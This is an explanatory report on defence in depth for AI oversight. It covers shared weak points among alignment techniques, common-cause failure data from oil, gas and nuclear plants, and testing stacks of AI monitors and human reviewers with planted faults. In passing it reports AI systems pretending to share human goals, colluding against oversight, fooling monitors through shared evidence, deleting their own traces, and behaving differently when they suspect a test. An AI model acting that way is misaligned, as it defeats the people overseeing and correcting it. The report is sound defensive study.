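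Combining a probe with a check that reads text may work better than using two of either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe and a text classifier ranked test conversations less similarly than two text classifiers did, although all of them learned from the same kind of data. The probe and text classifier together also stopped more attacks than two text classifiers did. However, the rankings cover all the conversations, so they don't show directly how often both checks missed the same attacks.

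### Seven safety techniques and seven weak points

Yang could count joint misses because all the checks had judged the same actions. No such record exists for techniques meant to keep much more capable future AI systems safe. Dung and Mai, in work first posted in October 2025, instead asked which conditions might make each technique fail. Most of these techniques shape an AI system during training rather than check its output, but the argument for combining them is the same.

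The seven techniques were:

- *Human feedback:* people rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.
- *AI feedback:* another model rates the answers according to written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training:* a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
- *Debate:* two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
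- *Representation engineering:* researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty.
- *Iterated amplification:* a person divides a hard task among AI helpers, and the helpers then learn from the combined result.
- *Scientist AI:* a proposed system explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

The seven conditions were:

- *Cost:* developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance that the technique involves.
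- *Capability:* AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Deception:* models begin pretending to share human goals early in their development.
- *Collusion:* AI systems cooperate to undermine oversight.
- *Spread:* training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- *Evaluation:* judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
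- *Generalisation:* a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique may fail under that condition.

| | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
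| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |

The first three techniques share five weak points, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a common starting point, since all three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from large amounts of text. All three also need someone or something to evaluate the model's answers. They are the cheapest techniques to use, so a developer could easily build a stack from them with little variety.

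Debate and representation engineering share only the generalisation problem. Dung and Mai think combining them is promising if they are compatible, though they know of no highly general system that uses debate. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share only the problem of cost. Private developers may not accept that cost for fear of falling behind, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them.

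### How much the table can show

The entries are judgements based on arguments, some of which make strong assumptions. Debate gets a "no" for deception because of mathematical results in which honest strategies win under idealised conditions. Scientist AI also gets a "no" because a system without goals would have no reason to deceive, but this argument assumes developers can build a capable system without goals. AI feedback gets a "yes" for the spread of bad behaviour by analogy with human feedback. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI look best apart from cost, but neither has produced a leading AI system, so researchers have had less chance to discover their weak points.

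The paper's text also differs from its table in places. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would raise its count of weak points from two to four. The text lists capability as a weak point of Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear".

Techniques that share a weak point need not fail together often. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weak point if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so a technique marked "yes" for a condition may have a small chance of failing under it or be almost certain to fail. Suppose two techniques each fail 10% of the time, and only under one shared condition. If their failures are independent whenever the condition is present, the chance that both fail depends on how common the condition is and how likely it is to make each technique fail.

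| How often the condition is present | Chance that each technique fails when it is present | Both fail overall |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | 1% |
| Half the time | 20% | 2% |
| A tenth of the time | 100% | 10% |

All three rows would look the same in Dung and Mai's table, even though the techniques in the first row are independent despite their shared weak point, and the second technique in the last row adds nothing. Counting shared weak points can therefore suggest where to look for joint failures but can't estimate how likely they are, since one severe condition that defeats every technique matters more than five mild ones.

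Techniques with no weak point in common can also fail together. Dung and Mai say that their list of conditions is incomplete and that all safety techniques depend on fallible people and equipment. They left out monitoring of finished systems, the closest equivalent to the checks in Yang's study, but suggest that monitoring methods could be valuable additions because they work differently.

Dung told Foom, an online magazine, that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth requires for AI. A reader of Foom's article objected that past correlations don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen at once. The article's author accepted the criticism. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post, partly answers this objection by arguing that an AI system would not know exactly which safety techniques its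 developers had in place. That helps only while the system lacks this knowledge, so it is a weak basis for assuming that the techniques fail independently. The comparison is still useful, because a weak point that every technique shares is dangerous with or without an adversary.

Dung and Mai say researchers should often favour techniques with unusual weak points over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions as existing techniques. This is good advice only if the unusual technique works well enough when the others fail, and the table doesn't show whether it does. Representation engineering gets a "no" for collusion because it doesn't rely on one AI system to oversee another. If two debating systems colluded against their human judge, representation engineering would still have to make at least one of them honest, and researchers would have to test separately whether it can.

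## How can independence be designed in and tested?

Engineers who want components to fail separately look for root causes and coupling factors. A *root cause* is whatever makes a component fail, such as sand in a pipe or a wrong calibration. A *coupling factor* exposes several components to the same root cause, as when one technician calibrates every sensor on a tank. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a 2015 study of Norwegian oil and gas plants, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues explain that a joint failure needs both, so removing either one prevents it.

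The first four examples below come from that study, and the last recalls the Xi'an air samplers.

| What the components share | How they can fail together | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Air left in one hydraulic unit after an overhaul slows several shutdown valves | Separate supplies |
| Location | Sea spray reaches a whole set of flame detectors | Weather protection or separate sites |
| Maintenance | One person miscalibrates every level sensor on a tank | Different people for different sensors |
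| Method | A change in a liquid's density misleads every sensor of one type | A second way of measuring |
| Access | One key or password opens everything | Separate keys, held by different people |

Varying the method may lead a plant's technicians to make more mistakes, because they get less practice with each kind of device. Hauge and colleagues think variety is worth this risk for level sensors, which can work less well when the liquid changes, but less so for valves and pressure sensors, which are more predictable.

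The researchers also found that staff often replaced a failed detector with another of the same type, or lubricated a stuck valve, without finding out why it had failed. When a failure came from a mistake in design, installation or maintenance, the researchers asked whether the same mistake could have disabled other components. A company can ask this after any single failure, without waiting for several components to fail together.

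### How much data lies behind a beta factor?

When engineers have few records of joint failures, they assign a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as separation, training and maintenance. The answers give a beta factor between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. The scale is coarse, so better separation may not change the figure.

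Field data suggest higher values. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six sites and counted dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had not detected.

| Equipment | Failures | Failures in shared events | Suggested beta factor | Earlier handbook value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
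| Process sensors | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

If two process sensors each fail 1% of the time, raising the beta factor from 6% to 15% raises their joint failure rate from about 0.07% to 0.16%.

The new figures are uncertain too. Among the level sensors, 13 of 54 failures occurred in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two sensors. Counting all 13 gives a beta factor of 24%. Treating each event as the failure of a pair gives 13%, and a third method, which assumes the sensors work in groups of nine, gives 18%. For certain equipment, some sites had no shared failures while others had many. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), the Norwegian industry's reference for such figures, has since updated its beta factors using much more data.

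Nuclear plants have better records, but new data are becoming scarce. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that common-cause failures at American plants fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, only two of which were complete failures. The decline is good for safety but makes future estimates harder. The researchers are still studying whether operating records can support similar figures for digital control systems.

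Industrial beta factors would be far too low for some pairs of model judges. The joint misses of Haiku and Opus in Yang's study correspond to a beta factor of about 46%. A company with no data on its own AI checks can use a pessimistic figure for planning, but it should replace that figure with one measured by testing those checks.

### A procedure for a sensor, a judge and a reviewer

The water company can start by listing what each check depends on.

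| | Analyser | Model judge | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Water from the sampling line | The report and the plant's logs | The report, the logs and the judge's verdict |
| Training or calibration | A reference solution | Public text and reports that engineers labelled | Company training and past reports |
| Set up or trained by | Instrument contractor | AI team and vendor | Operations department |
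| People who can alter it or its inputs | Holders of the cabinet key | AI team, vendor and anyone who can edit the logs | Anyone who can edit the logs |

It then needs to trace each input back to its origin. Here, all three checks trace back to the same sampling line. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of monitors that approve AI agents' actions. In that study, every method that reliably fooled the monitors worked through a shared source of evidence.

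The company can then make four changes:

1. The engineer tests a water sample from a different tap with a portable kit, so that one check no longer depends on the sampling line.
2. The AI system that writes the report loses the ability to edit the logs. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* recommends records that nobody can overwrite and that agents cannot write to, because people can induce agents to delete their own traces.
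3. The software hides the judge's verdict until the engineer has recorded hers. She can see the readings beforehand, since evidence without a verdict seems to do less harm. If she first rejects the report and then changes her mind, the report still waits for another reviewer.
4. The company records which model actually answered each request, along with every verdict.

The last change matters because a vendor may supply a different model from the one requested. Yang requested one version of Opus, but another version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a log field that named the model. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so it could easily have looked like a difference between the collections.

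### Planting known faults

Even when checks are separate on paper, a company needs to test them on cases it already knows are bad to learn how often they fail together. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose testing the oversight of AI agents by planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring what share gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They cite as precedents American airport security, which projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories, which must analyse samples whose known results the regulator does not disclose to them.

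*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) describes such a test of automated checks. Ghafouri started with 193 correct records of an AI agent or a script carrying out tasks in a simulated hospital system. She then made 416 faulty copies, each with one inserted error, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six model judges assessed the faulty and correct records separately.

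When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct records and were no more likely to flag faulty ones. A test with only faulty records would have made them appear to catch more than half of the errors. Ghafouri therefore scored each judge by how much more often it flagged a faulty record than the correct original, a method that *trajectory-judge* (2026) had applied to 251 planted faults.

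She also ran every fault through a rule-based checker. The table shows how it compared with a majority of the judges when they saw the full record.

| Planted fault | Number | Caught by the rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Wrongly reported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
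| All eight types | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the faults. The 3% that both missed were all wrongly reported values. About one in five faults of that type got past both, which the overall miss rate alone would not show. The test can't measure the rules' false alarms, because Ghafouri accepted a record as correct only if it passed the rules.

The water company should plant faults at several points, because a fault tests only the checks that come after it. Changing a figure in a report tests whether anyone compares the report with the logs. Only stale water in the sampling line, or water with a known low chlorine level, tests whether the stack of checks still works when the analyser gives a misleading reading. Someone must also make sure that no report containing a planted fault is sent out.

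For each fault, the company should record every check's verdict on one line, so that it can count how many faults got past one check, two checks or all three. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning, whether the change affects the system that does the work or the one that checks it. A new writing model can make errors that an unchanged judge is bad at catching.

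### How many faults are enough?

If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* planted faults produce no joint miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If there are no joint misses in 300 faults, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is 1% at 95% confidence. With none in 3,000 faults, the limit is 0.1%. Each joint miss raises the limit.

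| Joint misses found | Upper limit | With 300 faults | With 3,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.1% | 0.21% |

A stack that meets the target can easily fail this test. If its true joint miss rate is 0.05%, half the target of 0.1%, the chance of no joint misses in 3,000 faults is only 22%.

The engineer's time is the main expense. At ten minutes per report, 3,000 faults would take her 500 hours. But a fault that the judge or the analyser catches can't be a joint miss, so she needs to review only those that both miss. In the earlier example with a 2% common cause, two checks miss about 2.65% of bad reports, which leaves her about 80 faults. The company still learns whether each of the 3,000 was a joint miss, provided her verdict doesn't depend on the others'. She also needs to see good reports and some easier faults,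 or she will soon guess that every report she gets is bad.

The faults must also differ from one another. If the company makes 3,000 faults by varying 30 templates, and variants of the same template tend to be caught or missed together, the test may be little more informative than one with 30 independent faults. The upper limit would then be about 10%. The same arithmetic applies to each type of fault, so catching all 60 examples of one type supports a limit of only 5% for that type.

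### Planted faults and real ones

The 3/*n* rule accounts for chance in sampling but not for differences between planted faults and real ones. People plant the faults they can think of, and they may share the misconceptions of those who built the checks. Ghafouri inserted one error at a time, while real errors can be more complicated. Her rules also flagged nine of the 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In these nine, the agent correctly decided that no order was needed but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. In the most similar fault she had planted, the agent placed an order without checking the laboratory result.

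Planted faults can also contain clues. In Yang's collections, 126 of the 560 dangerous actions had a description with a word that gave the answer away. When a DeepSeek judge saw the descriptions in one collection, its misses, including referrals to a person, fell from seven to zero. Reviewers and models may also behave differently if they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well a stack detects real problems.

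Ghanem suggests combining flaws that the system under test produced with flaws from an independent source. The system's own flaws show whether the checks share its blind spots, while the others show how well the checks work in general. The water company could add its own past errors and near misses, and ask someone outside the project to design faults meant to get past all three checks. If the designed faults get through far more often than the others, the 3/*n* limit is weak evidence of how safe the stack is against an attacker.

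### False alarms and the price of another check

Any check can stop a good case, so false alarms accumulate. If *k* independent checks each stop a share *f* of good cases, together they stop

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Three checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate together stop 14.3% of good cases. The table applies this rate to 10,000 reports, of which 100 are bad. The number of missed bad reports comes from the earlier example, in which each check misses 10% of bad reports and a common cause defeats every check in 2% of them.

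| Checks | Good reports stopped | Bad reports missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 965 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1,412 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1,836 | 2.0 |

The third check stops 447 more good reports and catches 0.6 more bad ones, or about 745 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Making the common cause rarer adds no false alarms. The company could keep total false alarms at 5% by making each of the three checks less sensitive, so that each stops only 1.7% of good reports. Each check would then usually miss more bad reports.

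When faults are rare, most warnings from even a good check are false. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records were faulty, only 25% of her strongest judge's warnings would be real. If 5% were faulty, 63% would be real.

Using one better check is preferable to adding a second layer if the better check misses fewer bad cases than the two layers would together, with a similar rate of false alarms. If a judge misses 10% of bad reports and a second judge catches half of those, the two together miss 5%, so a single judge that misses 4% would be better. But if a set of rules catches 88% of the first judge's misses, as Yang's rules did for Opus, the combination misses only 1.2%, which is much harder for a single judge to match. The added layer has to be competent as well as different. Yang's weak blocklist added almost nothing to three judges.

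Better evidence can help more than additional judges. Ghafouri's study scored judges by the share of faulty records they flagged minus the share of correct records they flagged. Combining six judges raised the score from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85. Letting judges see the hospital system's responses as well as the agent's actions raised the average judge's score by 0.39. The choice of judge can matter just as much. In *trajectory-judge*, one judge flagged all 50 runs in which an agent had used the wrong tool and none of the matching correct runs, while a smaller judge could not tell the two apart.

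A better check is not worth buying if it improves only on cases that the existing checks already catch. A more capable judge that reads the same stale logs would approve the same bad reports, so the water company would do better to spend the money on a second sampling line. It can compare the options by testing each one on faults that have already got past all three checks, and then on new faults.

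### Has anyone tested a whole stack?

Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag. Apollo Research has tested automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real records of agents' work, but these tests did not include the human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step or the AI summaries that precede it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The studies by Yang and Ghafouri measured joint misses by automated checks and also did not include human reviewers.

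The missing test matters because people in these systems seldom act as an additional check on every case. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. When monitors don't block actions themselves, people can stop a problem only if a monitor flags it, the filter passes it on and the reviewer recognises it. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, together they catch 73% of problems. Three independent checks that each examined every case and caught 90% of problems would together catch 99.9%.

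Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws across all of the agents' activity, because a test limited to flagged records would leave out every problem the monitors had missed.
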